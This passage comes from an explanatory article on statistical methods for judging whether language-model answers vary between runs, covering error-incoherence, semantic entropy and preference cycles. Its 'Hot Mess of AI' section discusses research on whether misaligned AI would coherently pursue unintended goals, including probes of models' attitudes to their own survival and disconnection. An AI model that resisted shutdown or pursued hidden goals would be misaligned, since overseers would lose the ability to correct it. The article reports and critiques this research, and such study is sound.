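n_eff = n(1 − ρ) / (1 + ρ)

independent runs. With ρ = 0.8, the 200 verdicts are worth about 22 fresh runs.

The loss is usually smaller when the aim is to find a correlation between two things that both vary over the conversation, such as the model's strictness and the user's rudeness. The effective sample size then depends on the product of their two correlations:

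n_eff = n(1 − ρ_x ρ_y) / (1 + ρ_x ρ_y)

*The Autocorrelation Blind Spot* (Schessl, 2026) works through an example with 200 turns, ρ_x = 0.8, ρ_y = 0.33 and an observed correlation of 0.15. If the turns were independent, the p-value would be 0.034, which counts as significant. The formula reduces them to about 117 effective turns, which raises the p-value to 0.11. The first formula, which the paper uses as a cautious lower bound on the number of effective turns, gives a p-value of about 0.50.

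Schessl then examined 202 conversations between people and chatbots for links between 66 numerical measures and labels such as whether a reply was manipulative. Of 113 tests, 65 were significant when the analysis treated turns as independent, but only 35 when it resampled whole conversations. Resampling here means drawing 202 conversations at random, with repeats allowed, and recalculating the correlation 2,000 times to see how much it varies. The method also accounts for differences between conversations, which can be large. One correlation was 0.186 across all turns but only 0.024 within conversations.

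The 30 findings that dropped out may still be true, because a stricter test also misses more real effects. The sample has only four users, one of whom supplied 79% of the turns. In three public collections of dialogue, the same correction removed at most 5.3% of the findings. The safest choice is still to start afresh for each application, or to treat each conversation as one observation.

### A baseline from identical runs

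The clearest example of an identical-run baseline comes from *Same Person, Different Advice*, an October 2026 audit of financial advice. Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) took 800 real households from a US survey that asked people in 2007, and again in 2009, how much financial risk they would take. They gave seven models each household's 2007 finances twice, once with each risk answer, and asked what percentage of its financial assets should be in stocks. For the baseline, they sent each prompt for the first 200 households twice, unchanged.

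| Model | Identical prompts | The two risk answers, all households | The two risk answers, where they differed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 1.0 | 10.5 | 24.1 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 2.8 | 12.9 | 27.4 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 1.0 | 13.8 | 32.2 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 1.5 | 15.3 | 34.7 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.6 | 14.9 | 35.1 |
| Grok 4.7 | 1.7 | 15.3 | 34.9 |
| Mistral Large 4 | 4.2 | 16.3 | 34.3 |

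The numbers are average changes in the recommended share of stocks, in percentage points, ignoring direction. Because rises and falls don't cancel when direction is ignored, random variation keeps this average above zero even if the risk answer has no effect. The first column measures that noise and shows that it accounts for very little of a 10-point change.

The usual summary of 0.6 to 4.2 points against 10 to 16 understates the contrast. The figures imply that only about 41% of the households gave a different risk answer the second time. For the rest, the two prompts were identical, which lowers the average. Where the answer changed, the advice moved by 24 to 35 points.

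The researchers repeated part of the study at temperature zero and found no detectable difference in the size of these swings, which fits the baseline. The swings are a recurring pattern, not sampling noise. However, they are not reasoning instability in the sense used here, because a client's attitude to risk is relevant to the advice.

It is harder to say whether the models react too strongly. People's answers to the risk question are unreliable, with a correlation of only 0.47 between the two years. Bakshi and colleagues estimate that the advice moved 2.4 to 3.3 times as much as it would if the models discounted the answers for this unreliability. The estimate assumes that a model told that an answer is very reliable will use it as it would use a perfect measure of attitude. Nobody can check this assumption from the models' outputs.

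A real pattern can also have a different cause from the obvious one. Advice changed by 17.1 points on average for the poorest third of households and by 11.2 for the richest third, but this gap may reflect age rather than wealth. Poorer households were also younger, and the models change their advice more for younger clients. After adjustment for age, income and education, the link with wealth was no longer distinguishable from zero. The data therefore contradict the null model in which wealth makes no difference, but not the one in which it makes no difference among people of the same age.

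### Comparing runs with questions

The baseline in the financial audit is in percentage points. To express run-to-run noise as a share of all the variation in a test, researchers use the intraclass correlation:

ICC = variance between questions / (variance between questions + variance between runs of the same question)

A value of 1 means that each question gets the same mark in every run, and a value near 0 means that almost all the variation is between runs of the same question. In *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025) ran questions from two tests 64 times each. GAIA questions require several steps and tools, and FRAMES questions require facts from several documents. The last column of the table follows from the variances they report.

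| Test and model, with web search | Accuracy | ICC | Chance that two runs get the same mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA, hardest level, GPT-4o | 6.6% | 0.30 | 91% |
| GAIA, hardest level, GPT-5 | 44.2% | 0.63 | 81% |
| FRAMES, GPT-4o | 63.5% | 0.74 | 87% |
| FRAMES, GPT-5 | 77.3% | 0.50 | 82% |

Mustahsan and colleagues conclude that GPT-5 was much more consistent than GPT-4o on the hardest GAIA questions because its ICC was twice as high, but GPT-4o's marks changed less often between runs. GPT-4o failed nearly every question, so its marks varied little from question to question, and a small amount of noise made up most of the total variation. As they acknowledge, a low ICC can mean either that the model is inconsistent or that the questions are about equally hard for it. The ICC measures how well one run separates the questions a model can do from those it can't. The agreement rate is a better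 measure of how often an answer changes.

### Splitting the variance by prompt, model and run

The ICC puts all variation into two groups. Generalizability theory, which psychologists developed for exams marked by several people, allows more. A researcher has several models score the same texts, with several wordings of the instructions and several runs of each combination, and then estimates how much of the variance comes from each source. The result is a coefficient, G, for how well the scores would hold up under other prompts and models that are equally acceptable. If P is the number of prompts, M the number of models and R the number of runs per combination,

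G = V_text / (V_text + V_text,prompt/P + V_text,model/M + V_text,prompt,model/(PM) + V_run/(PMR))

V_text is the variance from real differences between the texts. The next three terms describe how much judgements of which texts are better vary across prompts and models, and V_run is the variation between identical runs.

A tutorial from November 2026, Kishore (2026), in *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, shows what can go wrong without this. All its data are simulated. In the example, three models score 120 emails from learners of English, using four wordings of the same marking guide and five runs of each, for 7,200 scores. Repeated runs of a single configuration agreed very well. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement on which 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would give, ranged from 0.91 to 0.94. But for one prompt, one model and one run,

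G = 1.089 / (1.089 + 0.052 + 0.154 + 0.072 + 0.108) = 0.74

The runs agreed because they all used the same model, with the same preferences, and the same wording of the guide. Another model would have ranked the emails differently, and rerunning the first model can't reveal that.

| Prompts × models × runs | Scores per email | G |
|---|---|---|
| 1 × 1 × 1 | 1 | 0.74 |
| 1 × 1 × 5 | 5 | 0.78 |
| 4 × 1 × 1 | 4 | 0.84 |
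| 2 × 2 × 1 | 4 | 0.88 |
| 4 × 3 × 1 | 12 | 0.93 |
| 4 × 3 × 5 | 60 | 0.94 |

Extra runs helped least. Even infinitely many runs of one configuration would raise G only to 0.80, because they would remove only the last term of the formula. This result follows from the variances Kishore chose for the simulation, so it shows what could happen, not how real models behave.

*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) splits the variance in a safety test where three models judged whether 141 responses were safe. Differences between the judges accounted for 43.8% of the variance, and disagreements about particular responses for another 16.7%. Using three judges and three prompts instead of one of each would cut the standard error (the typical error of the average) by 49%, at nine times the cost. Adding two more prompts and running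 everything eight times would cut it by only another 5%, at 120 times the original cost. In *Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026), seven models scored the same texts, and only 34.4% of the variance came from the texts themselves.

Wang's results seem to point the other way, since averaging over runs often helped a great deal. This is because Wang compared pairs of models on the same questions, which cancels much of the variation in difficulty and leaves run-to-run noise as the larger part of what remains. In the loan study, many runs are therefore worthwhile for a claim about one model's reaction to one edit, but a claim about language models in general needs more models and prompts. In both cases, estimating the variances first helps in deciding how many runs, models and prompts to use. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues,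 2026), a report from the US standards institute NIST, also argues for explicit statistical models of this kind.

### Shuffling the labels

A permutation test shows how often chance alone would produce a difference as large as the drop from 14 approvals in 20 runs in March to 11 in 20 in September. The researcher pools the 40 verdicts, shuffles them into two groups of 20, records the difference in approvals, and repeats this many times. If the month made no difference, the month labels are arbitrary, and the real difference should look like the shuffled ones. A gap of three or more approvals in either direction occurs in about 51% of shuffles, so the drop could easily be chance. With the same rates in 100 runs each month (70 approvals against 55), a gap as large as the observed one occurs in only about 4%.

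Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, apply the method to free text, where there are no verdicts to count. They collect k answers to the original prompt and k to the changed one, and convert each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. They then measure how similar answers to the original prompt are to each other and to the answers to the changed prompt, and reduce the gap between the two sets of similarities to a single number. They shuffle the answers B times and recalculate that number each time. If c of the shuffles give a value at least as large as the real one,

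p = (1 + c) / (1 + B)

This test needs only black-box access, and the shuffling requires no new runs. A small p-value indicates a shift in meaning, but a large one doesn't prove that the answers are the same, because the similarity measure may miss the difference or k may be too small.

The shuffling has to match the design of the study. If each application has a salaried and a self-employed version, the researcher should swap labels only within each pair. If the data come from conversations with different prompts, the researcher should move whole conversations between groups, not single turns.

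### Testing many patterns at once

Someone who goes looking for patterns will rarely test just one. They may try employment, age, postcode, first name, the order of the facts and dozens more. If 50 imagined patterns are all absent and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false find at the 5% level is

1 − 0.95^50 = 92%

and the expected number of false finds is 2.5. Every pattern the researcher tried counts towards the 50, including those the final report leaves out.

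The strictest remedy is to divide the 5% threshold by the number of tests, so each of the 50 p-values has to be 0.1% or lower. Šidák's version sets the threshold at 1 − 0.95^(1/50), which is slightly more lenient. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) recommends it for confidence intervals in studies with fewer than 100 samples. The Benjamini–Hochberg method allows some false finds but limits their expected share of all finds. It sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last one that is no larger than its rank times 0.05/m, and accepts everything up to and including that one. If the tenth smallest of 50 p-values is below 1%, for example, at least ten patterns pass. *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't* (2026) describes this method as better suited to exploratory work, and *Incoherent Values?* (2026) uses it to test models'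 preferences.

Readers can also quickly check published results against the number of false positives expected by chance. Bakshi and colleagues reworded their prompt in three ways for seven models, and 5 of the 21 comparisons with the original wording were significant, when chance alone would produce about one. The wording therefore probably had some effect, but it changed the average swing by at most 2.5 points.

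A researcher can also run the test on data that contain no pattern and count the false alarms. *LLM GerryMandering* (2026) did this for a method that looks for combinations of personal attributes with an effect beyond the sum of their separate effects. The paper built artificial datasets from models' real answers, with no such combinations in them. The false alarm rate should have been 5%. It ranged from 3.5% to 9.0% across 12 settings, and only the 9.0% rate was clearly too high.

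### New runs, new items and the same scorer

Even a well-tested pattern may disappear when someone repeats the study. *Leakage, Recall and the Limits of Temporal Holdouts* (2026) collected models' forecasts about cancer trials twice. In the first collection, DeepSeek ranked the newest trials slightly better without enrolment figures than with them (0.710 against 0.686). In the second, it did much worse without them (0.682 against 0.781), and the paper concludes that the first result was "most likely noise".

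Repeating the same items checks only for run-to-run noise, while testing new items also shows whether the pattern depends on the original selection. When Bakshi and colleagues added 600 households to their first 200, the average swings fell only slightly, from 11.2–18.1 points to 10.3–15.7 points. Schessl's findings replicated less well in held-out conversations. Findings that had survived a conservative correction for dependence between turns reappeared 28.6% of the time, compared with 9.5% for those that had passed only the ordinary test.

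Repeating a measurement does not protect against an error that is the same every time. In Kishore's simulation, the artificial raters favoured long emails, and neither the reliability coefficients nor the agreement with human scores revealed this bias. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that much of the evidence for models' sensitivity to wording comes from a similar error in the scoring.

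One study gave seven models questions from six tests, with 12 wordings of the instructions, at temperature zero. On a test of school science, the usual scoring method takes the answer option to which the model assigns the highest probability and ignores the model's written answer. By this method, the accuracy of Google's small model Gemma-2 ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the wording, with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points. When another model compared the written answers with the correct one, the standard deviation fell to 0.5 points. The ranking of the four open models also became more consistent across wordings, with the average correlation rising from 0.30 to 0.92.

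The model acting as judge might have been too lenient, so Hua and colleagues had people mark a sample of answers to 50 questions from each test, and their marks closely matched the judge's. Mathematics results also showed little sensitivity to wording when marked by a carefully written program that recognises equivalent expressions. The problem is therefore crude scoring rules, not automatic scoring in general.

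Their conclusion is convincing for average scores but less so for single answers. In the human check, only 73% of the questions got the same mark under all 12 wordings, and on the hardest science test only 52% did. Even on the school science questions, where Gemma-2's accuracy barely changed, 14% of the sampled questions switched between right and wrong under at least one wording. Some of these changes may be marking mistakes or server effects, and repeating identical prompts a few times would have shown how many.

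## What does unstable answering say about a model's mistakes?

A model that gets a science question wrong in six runs out of ten may choose the same wrong option all six times or several different ones. Its accuracy is 40% either way. But repeating one mistake suggests that something steers the model towards it, while scattered mistakes look more like guesses. To distinguish them, researchers divide a model's error into bias and variance. This requires questions with a known right answer, so the loan verdicts can't be used.

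### Splitting an error into bias and variance

Bias is the part of a model's error that is the same in every run, and variance is the part that differs from run to run. Bias in this sense does not mean prejudice. Statisticians usually separate the two by training a model many times on different data. Here, the researcher instead runs one trained model many times on the same question.

Take a question with four options, of which A is right. Write each answer as a list of four numbers, with 1 for the chosen option and 0 for the others, so that A becomes (1, 0, 0, 0). Let y be the list for the right answer, f the list for one run, and f̄ the average list over many runs. If ‖ ‖² means the sum of the squared differences, then

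average of ‖y − f‖² = ‖y − f̄‖² + average of ‖f − f̄‖²

error = bias² + variance

Suppose the model chooses A in 40% of runs and each wrong option in 20%. Its average list is (0.4, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2), so

bias² = 0.6² + 3 × 0.2² = 0.48

variance = 1 − (0.4² + 3 × 0.2²) = 0.72

The total error is 1.20. Error-incoherence is the share of this error that comes from variance, here 0.72 / 1.20 = 0.6. A model that always chooses B has a squared bias of 2 and no variance, so its error-incoherence is 0. For a whole test, researchers add up the variance over all the questions and divide it by the sum of the total errors. A question the model always gets right adds nothing to either sum.

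With single-letter answers, the variance equals 1 minus the agreement rate, so measuring it takes no answer key, while measuring the bias does.

| Share of runs choosing A (right), B, C, D | Agreement rate | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|
| 0%, 100%, 0%, 0% | 100% | 0 |
| 40%, 60%, 0%, 0% | 52% | 0.40 |
| 25%, 25%, 25%, 25% | 25% | 0.50 |
| 40%, 20%, 20%, 20% | 28% | 0.60 |
| 90%, 10%, 0%, 0% | 82% | 0.90 |

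The model in the last row is right nine times out of ten and usually gives the same answer, yet it has the highest error-incoherence in the table, well above that of a model guessing at random. Its few mistakes all differ from its usual answer. A high value therefore means that a model tends not to repeat its mistakes, and a model that makes very few mistakes can still have a high value.

### The Hot Mess of AI

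Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) used this ratio in *The Hot Mess of AI* to study how advanced AI might go wrong. If a model consistently pursued a goal nobody intended, it would fail in the same way each time, so bias would dominate its errors. Variance would dominate the errors of a "hot mess", a model that fails differently each time. The phrase comes from a 2023 blog post by one of the researchers, Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, who conjectured that more intelligent systems behave less coherently.

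The team tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the open-weight Qwen3 family, all well behind the leading models at the end of 2026. Two of the tests, GPQA (difficult science questions) and MMLU (general knowledge), were multiple-choice. In SWE-bench, the models worked as agents that fix bugs in real software, and the researchers recorded which automated tests each fix passed. The team also asked the models about their attitudes to matters such as their own survival, with one answer to each question labelled as the safe one.

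The researchers ran each question at least 30 times. On GPQA and MMLU, they placed sample questions before the real one, drawing ten different sets of samples and running each set three times. The variance on these tests therefore includes the effect of the samples as well as the model's random word choice.

Hägele and colleagues' clearest result was that error-incoherence was higher on questions the models reasoned about for longer on average, across the tasks and leading models they tested. On SWE-bench, it rose with the number of actions. They also asked the attitude questions without answer options, a format in which bias has no clear meaning, and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. These differences generally grew with reasoning length too. In one of the most variable multiple-choice cases, Sonnet 4 switched between the two options of a question about being disconnected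 in almost every run.

Results for model size were mixed. On easy MMLU questions, larger Qwen3 models had lower error-incoherence than smaller ones. On the hardest questions, error-incoherence stayed level or rose with size, though the trend was noisy. It also rose on the hardest MMLU questions for Google's Gemma 3 models, but not for Meta's Llama 3 models. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained small networks to imitate a procedure that moves step by step to the lowest point of a mathematical function. As the networks grew from about 47,000 to 5 million parameters, their bias fell much faster than their variance.

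### Long and short runs of the same question

Models reason for longer about harder questions, so the link between reasoning length and error-incoherence might only reflect difficulty. To control for this, Hägele and colleagues split the runs on each GPQA question at the median reasoning length and calculated error-incoherence separately for the short and long runs. Both groups contain the same questions, so neither is harder. The long runs still had substantially higher error-incoherence, at nearly the same accuracy. Splitting the SWE-bench runs by number of actions gave the same pattern.

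With accuracy so similar, the difference probably comes from the variance, meaning the long runs disagreed more with one another. But this doesn't show that longer reasoning makes a model erratic, because the researchers didn't set the lengths of these runs. A run may be long because the model followed a bad idea and started again, and the same difficulty could make its answers vary more. When the researchers did intervene, by raising the reasoning budget, accuracy improved and error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4.

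A critic on LessWrong, a forum where many people discuss AI safety, offered another explanation for why answers vary more across long runs. On many questions, a short plausible argument can lead to only one or two of the options, while a long one can lead to several. The greater variation would then come from how the questions are built, whichever model answered them.

The within-question comparison can't rule this out, because it holds the question fixed but not the set of answers that an argument of a given length can support. The budget experiment is slight evidence against it. If length alone made more answers possible, bigger budgets should have made the answers vary more, but they mostly made them vary less. However, a bigger budget may help a model catch its own mistakes, which could hide the effect. Hägele and colleagues did not investigate the mechanism. The correlation is still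 useful, because a long run is a reason to check whether the model would give the same answer again, whatever made the run long.

### A disputed name

In the LessWrong post *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, RobertM (2026) objected that the experiments did not justify the paper's conclusions about future AI. Much of the objection is that the ratio has little to do with incoherence in the ordinary sense. RobertM imagines a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001. Its error-incoherence is at least 99.9%, but its errors are tiny, and the high ratio doesn't rule out that it coherently pursues a harmful goal. A broken model that gives the same answer to everything would count as perfectly coherent.

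RobertM also distinguishes a lack of ability from a wrong aim. The smallest networks in the imitation experiment had a large bias because they were bad at the task, not because they were capable and consistently worked towards the wrong thing.

One of the researchers agreed with some of these points and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more exact name. Hägele and colleagues later revised the blog post that accompanies the paper. They now write "error incoherence", describe the relationship with model intelligence as inconsistent, and call the link with long tasks their most robust finding. They still suggest that future failures may look more like industrial accidents than the pursuit of an unintended goal, but now call their results "a piece of evidence" for this. They also added a section on the method's limits.

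They kept their underlying argument. One of them replied to RobertM's example that a model with high variance and low bias would be less dangerous, because any wrong goal it pursued would change from run to run. That seems right about goals, if the model has any. But the multiple-choice results can't show whether a repeated mistake comes from a goal, because a misremembered fact would produce the same pattern of answers.

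### Why the ratio can rise as answers become steadier

A more technical criticism came in October 2026 from Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026), in *An Investigation of Model Coherence*. Hägele and colleagues' main measure for multiple-choice tests uses a logarithmic error instead of the squared one. It averages the runs in a way that, for single-letter answers, gives nearly all the weight to the most common answer. If g is the share of runs with the right answer and m is the share with the most common answer, Graham and colleagues' approximations give

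error-incoherence ≈ (1 − m) / (1 − g)

Whenever the most common answer is right, m equals g and the ratio is about 1, regardless of how often the model makes mistakes. The model that is right 40% of the time, with its errors spread evenly, scores about 1 instead of 0.6. Graham and colleagues ran invented results through the original code. Eight right answers and one wrong one scored 1.000, while one right answer and eight identical wrong ones scored 0.125. A split of four, three and two in favour of the right answer scored 0.997, and an even split between three options scored 0.940.

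Hägele and colleagues report similar trends with squared error, which has this quirk in a less extreme form. It can still rise while answers become steadier, as in this invented test of ten questions.

| | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Five questions | Always the same wrong answer | Always right |
| Five other questions | Right 60%, one wrong answer 40% | Right 80%, one wrong answer 20% |
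| Total variance | 2.4 | 1.6 |
| Total error | 14 | 2 |
| Error-incoherence | 0.17 | 0.80 |

The larger model changes its answers less often and makes far fewer mistakes, but its error-incoherence is nearly five times as high. It has learned to correctly answer questions that the smaller model always got wrong, which removes much of the bias from its total error, and most of the remaining error is variance.

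Something like this seems to have happened in the real data. Graham and colleagues recalculated the results for Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 with four other measures, including the entropy of the answers, the chance that two runs disagree, and how often the model fails a question it usually gets right. On the hardest fifth of MMLU questions, all four measures were lower for the largest model in each family than for the smallest. They found the same on GPQA.

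The two sets of results are compatible. As models grow, their answers change less often, but most of their remaining mistakes can still be ones they don't repeat. The evidence doesn't support the stronger claim that larger models behave more erratically.

The re-measurement covers model size but not reasoning length. Rising accuracy can't explain the result for length, because accuracy fell on the questions that took the models longest.

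### Using disagreement as a warning

Someone who asks a model a real question usually has no answer key, so they can't calculate the bias. But they can ask several times and treat disagreement among the answers as a sign that the answer may be wrong.

The best-known method of this kind is semantic entropy, which Lorenz Kuhn, Yarin Gal and Sebastian Farquhar introduced in 2023. Entropy measures how widely a set of answers spreads over different groups:

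H = −Σ_c p_c ln p_c

where p_c is the share of answers in group c. It is zero when all the answers belong to one group, and largest when every answer has a group to itself. For semantic entropy, the groups are meanings. A second model checks whether two answers imply each other, and if they do, they go into the same group.

Suppose someone asks a model for the capital of Australia ten times and gets ten differently worded replies, seven naming Canberra and three naming Sydney. Grouping the replies by meaning gives an entropy of only 0.61, while counting each wording as a different answer raises it to ln 10, or 2.30, which suggests complete confusion.

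When the answers are numbers or letters, a researcher can compare them directly. Arana, Carandang and colleagues (2026) tested this simpler version in *When Models Hesitate*, a paper from a student workshop at the language-technology conference ACL. They used 50 school mathematics problems, 50 MMLU questions and 30 instructions with a rule that a program can check, such as writing a sentence about the weather without any digits. Four models (GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5) answered each prompt five times at temperature 0.7, giving 520 prompt-model pairs. The researchers treated the most common of the five answers as the model's answer.

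| | Pairs | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| All five runs agreed | 421 | 40 (9.5%) |
| At least one run differed | 99 | 61 (61.6%) |

Answers were clearly less reliable when the runs disagreed. The published figures imply that even when four of the five runs agreed, the majority was wrong about half the time. Refusing to answer whenever the runs disagreed would have left 81% of the prompts answered and raised accuracy from about 81% to 90.5%.

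But 40 of the 101 wrong answers came with complete agreement, and the warning worked much better on some tasks than on others. Researchers often summarise such a signal by its AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen right one, with ties counted as half. AUC is 0.5 for a useless signal and 1 for a perfect one. In Arana and colleagues' study, the AUC was 0.963 for the instructions, 0.680 for mathematics and 0.656 for the MMLU questions.

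The high figure for the instructions is partly due to how the researchers recorded the answers. For these prompts, they noted only whether each reply obeyed the rule, so a change of "answer" was always a change between right and wrong. An AUC of 0.963 is possible only if at least 28 of the 30 errors on the instructions came with disagreement. That leaves at most 33 errors with disagreement among the 71 on the other two tasks, which means that fewer than half of the mistakes on ordinary questions with a definite answer could be spotted this way.

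Arana and colleagues also found that their measure did about as well as semantic entropy. A different result was unlikely because their version of semantic entropy grouped numbers and letters by exact match, which makes the two calculations practically the same. Grouping by meaning should matter more for free text, which they did not test.

They then asked the model again wherever the runs had disagreed, this time with step-by-step reasoning, which raised accuracy from 80.6% to 92.3%. The 40 wrong answers on which all five runs agreed make up exactly the remaining 7.7%, so the new prompt apparently corrected every mistake on which the runs had disagreed. Using the new prompt in every case gave 100% accuracy, which is suspiciously high. If this result is right, the models could have avoided all 40 repeated mistakes with another prompt, so a mistake that appears in every run is not necessarily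 beyond a model's ability.

### Signs of trouble within one run

Asking a model a question five times takes about five times as much compute as asking once. In *I May Not Have Articulated Myself Clearly* (February 2026), Chen, Cheng and colleagues looked for a warning of mistakes in a single run. At each token, their method computes two numbers from the probabilities of the 50 most likely next tokens and adds them. The first is entropy, which is high when several tokens are about equally likely. The second is Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how much the probabilities have changed since the previous token. The instability score is the largest sum in the run.

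Chen and colleagues call the method black-box, but it needs word probabilities, which go beyond black-box access in the sense used here.

On school mathematics problems, the score had an AUC of 0.66 to 0.74 for two small models (1 to 1.5 billion parameters). Across a wider set of runs, which included larger models and questions that need several facts, the AUC ranged from 0.57 to 0.78. Longer runs have more chances to produce a high peak, so the researchers also calculated the score from only the first 50 tokens. This gave AUCs of 0.61 and 0.67 for the two small models.

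The divergence was of little use without the entropy, and the AUC for one of the models fell to about 0.52, close to chance. Large changes from one token to the next are normal in any text. For example, "York" is very likely after "New" but very unlikely to come again right after "New York". The signal seems to be useful mostly because it measures ordinary uncertainty about the next word. There is less evidence that it detects the moment when a model's reasoning becomes unstable.

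Accuracy was also higher when the peak came early. In 100 runs of one model, accuracy was 46% when the peak came in the first quarter of the run and 14% when it came in the second half. Chen and colleagues suggest that a model has time to recover from early trouble. The 14% figure comes from only 14 runs, two of which gave the right answer, but earlier peaks still went with higher accuracy when the researchers looked for the peak only within a fixed opening stretch.

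On ReClor, a test of logical reasoning, instability was a misleading warning of mistakes, because higher instability tended to go with right answers. The small models got very few of these questions right, and most of their mistakes were what Chen and colleagues call "stable-but-wrong".

### Mistakes that repeat in every run

No warning based on disagreement can detect a stable mistake, which is pure bias with no variance, because such a warning only compares the answers with one another. If ten runs all give B, the entropy is zero whether B is right or wrong.

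Averaging has the same limit. When Hägele and colleagues combined several o4-mini answers to each GPQA question, the variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers, but the bias stayed the same. With enough answers, only the errors the model makes consistently remain.

*Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) strictly defines consistent mistakes. The model's answer at temperature zero must be wrong, and 15 further answers drawn at random must all mean the same as the first. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, cites that study's results for semantic entropy, which had an AUC of 0.88 for mistakes that varied between runs and 0.46 for those that did not. A value slightly below chance makes sense because completely consistent mistakes have the lowest possible entropy, while some right answers come with a little disagreement.

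More runs can expose a mistake only if the model sometimes gives a different answer. If a model gives the same wrong answer 90% of the time, the chance that every run gives that answer is 59% with five runs and 21% with fifteen.

Reasoning seems to make a model's remaining mistakes more alike. Althoubi tested Qwen3 models with 8 and 32 billion parameters, switching their reasoning on and off while keeping the weights the same. Each model answered every problem eight times. Althoubi then calculated how often the wrong answers to each problem agreed.

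| Test and model size | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (mathematics), 8 billion | 38% | 51% |
| MATH-500 (mathematics), 32 billion | 30% | 49% |
| GPQA, 8 billion | 65% | 77% |
| GPQA, 32 billion | 61% | 74% |

The rate rose in all ten comparisons, which covered five tests. Reasoning also made the models more accurate, so the wrong answers in the two modes came from different sets of problems. Althoubi therefore repeated the analysis on problems that a model got wrong at least twice in both modes. The rate again rose in all nine comparisons that had enough problems.

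This does not necessarily contradict the finding that longer reasoning goes with less consistent errors. One result comes from switching reasoning on, and the other from comparing long and short runs when it is already on. The two measures also treat right answers differently. If a model alternates between the right answer and a single wrong one, Althoubi's rate is 100% because the wrong answers always match, but the variance is still large because it also reflects the switches between right and wrong.

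With reasoning, the average share of problems on which fewer than half the answers were right fell from 37% to 14%, so there were far fewer mistakes to catch. But when the model did make a mistake, another run was more likely to repeat it, so disagreement between runs was less likely to reveal it.

Researchers can expose some repeated mistakes by changing the prompt in a way that shouldn't matter. Althoubi cites a study by Ding in which GPT-4.1 was wrong on 48% of the GPQA questions where more than 80% of its answers agreed. The figure is rough because the data came from students' separate runs and nobody recorded the exact model versions. When a control test in the same study shuffled the answer options, the accuracy of the majority answer fell from 50% to 29%. Some of the agreement apparently came from a preference for a position in the list, which identical prompts can't reveal because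 the options never move.

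## Do contradictory choices come from noise or from several stable preferences?

Many judgements have no right answer, so nobody can split a model's errors into bias and variance, but its choices can still contradict one another. Suppose a bank asks a model to compare three loan applicants, two at a time. The model picks Ann over Ben, Ben over Carla, and Carla over Ann. No ranking produces all three choices. They form a preference cycle, which violates transitivity, the rule that anyone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.

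A single cycle proves little, because the model may choose differently in the next run. Researchers therefore estimate, for each pair of options, P_xy, the share of runs in which the model picks x over y. One explanation for these rates is that the model follows a single ranking, but noise sometimes reverses a choice. Another is that the model has several rankings, each free of cycles, and draws one of them for each choice. In both explanations, a ranking only describes the model's choices, and the network need not store it.

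### How consistent rankings can add up to a cycle

Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, in *Transitivity of Preferences* (2011), show how several stable preferences can produce contradictory choices. In their example, an academic adviser lets a student offer her two meeting places and always picks the nearer one. She teaches in a different building on each of three days, so her ranking of the places changes with the day. Over the term, she chooses the alumni centre over the library two thirds of the time, the library over the coffee shop two thirds of the time, and the coffee shop over the alumni centre two thirds of the time. These totals form a cycle even though her choices on any one day are consistent.

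If we label the options x, y and z, her three equally weighted rankings are xyz, yzx and zxy. Two of the three put x above y, two put y above z, and two put z above x. The Marquis de Condorcet described the same paradox in majority voting in 1785.

A mixture of rankings can't produce every set of rates, however. Any ranking with x above y and y above z also has x above z. If x beats y in 90% of draws and y beats z in 90%, both must hold in at least 80% of draws, so x must beat z at least that often. In general,

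P_xz ≥ P_xy + P_yz − 1

This is called the triangle inequality. With up to five options, a set of rates fits some mixture of rankings if and only if every three options satisfy the inequality, whichever is called x, y or z. With six or more options, satisfying the inequality is no longer enough, and a program has to search for weights on all possible rankings.

Suppose a model picks x over y 90% of the time, y over z 90% of the time, and x over z only 60% of the time. A single ranking of x, then y, then z fits these choices if the error rate can be 10% for the first two pairs and 40% for the third. No mixture of rankings fits, because at least 80% of the rankings in the mixture would have to place x above y and y above z, and therefore x above z.

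The literature uses the name "random utility" for both explanations. In its general form, each option has a numerical utility that varies from choice to choice, and the chooser takes the option with the higher one:

P_xy = Pr(U_x > U_y)

If the utilities can vary together in any way, this is the mixture model, because every draw puts the options in some order. Other researchers use the name for a narrower model, in which each option has a fixed score plus independent noise of the same kind, U_x = θ_x + ε_x. There is then one underlying ranking, and the further apart two options are on it, the less often noise reverses the choice. The rates must satisfy strong stochastic transitivity:

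if P_xy ≥ ½ and P_yz ≥ ½, then P_xz ≥ max(P_xy, P_yz)

| P_xy, P_yz, P_xz | Majority choices | One ranking with uniform noise | Mixture of rankings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 67%, 67%, 33% | Cycle | No, P_xz must be at least 67% | Yes |
| 90%, 90%, 60% | Order xyz | No, P_xz must be at least 90% | No, P_xz must be at least 80% |
| 70%, 70%, 84% | Order xyz | Yes | Yes |

Both the adviser's rates and the 90-90-60 rates violate strong stochastic transitivity, so a violation is evidence against one ranking with uniform noise but not by itself evidence for several rankings.

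### Testing for one noisy ranking

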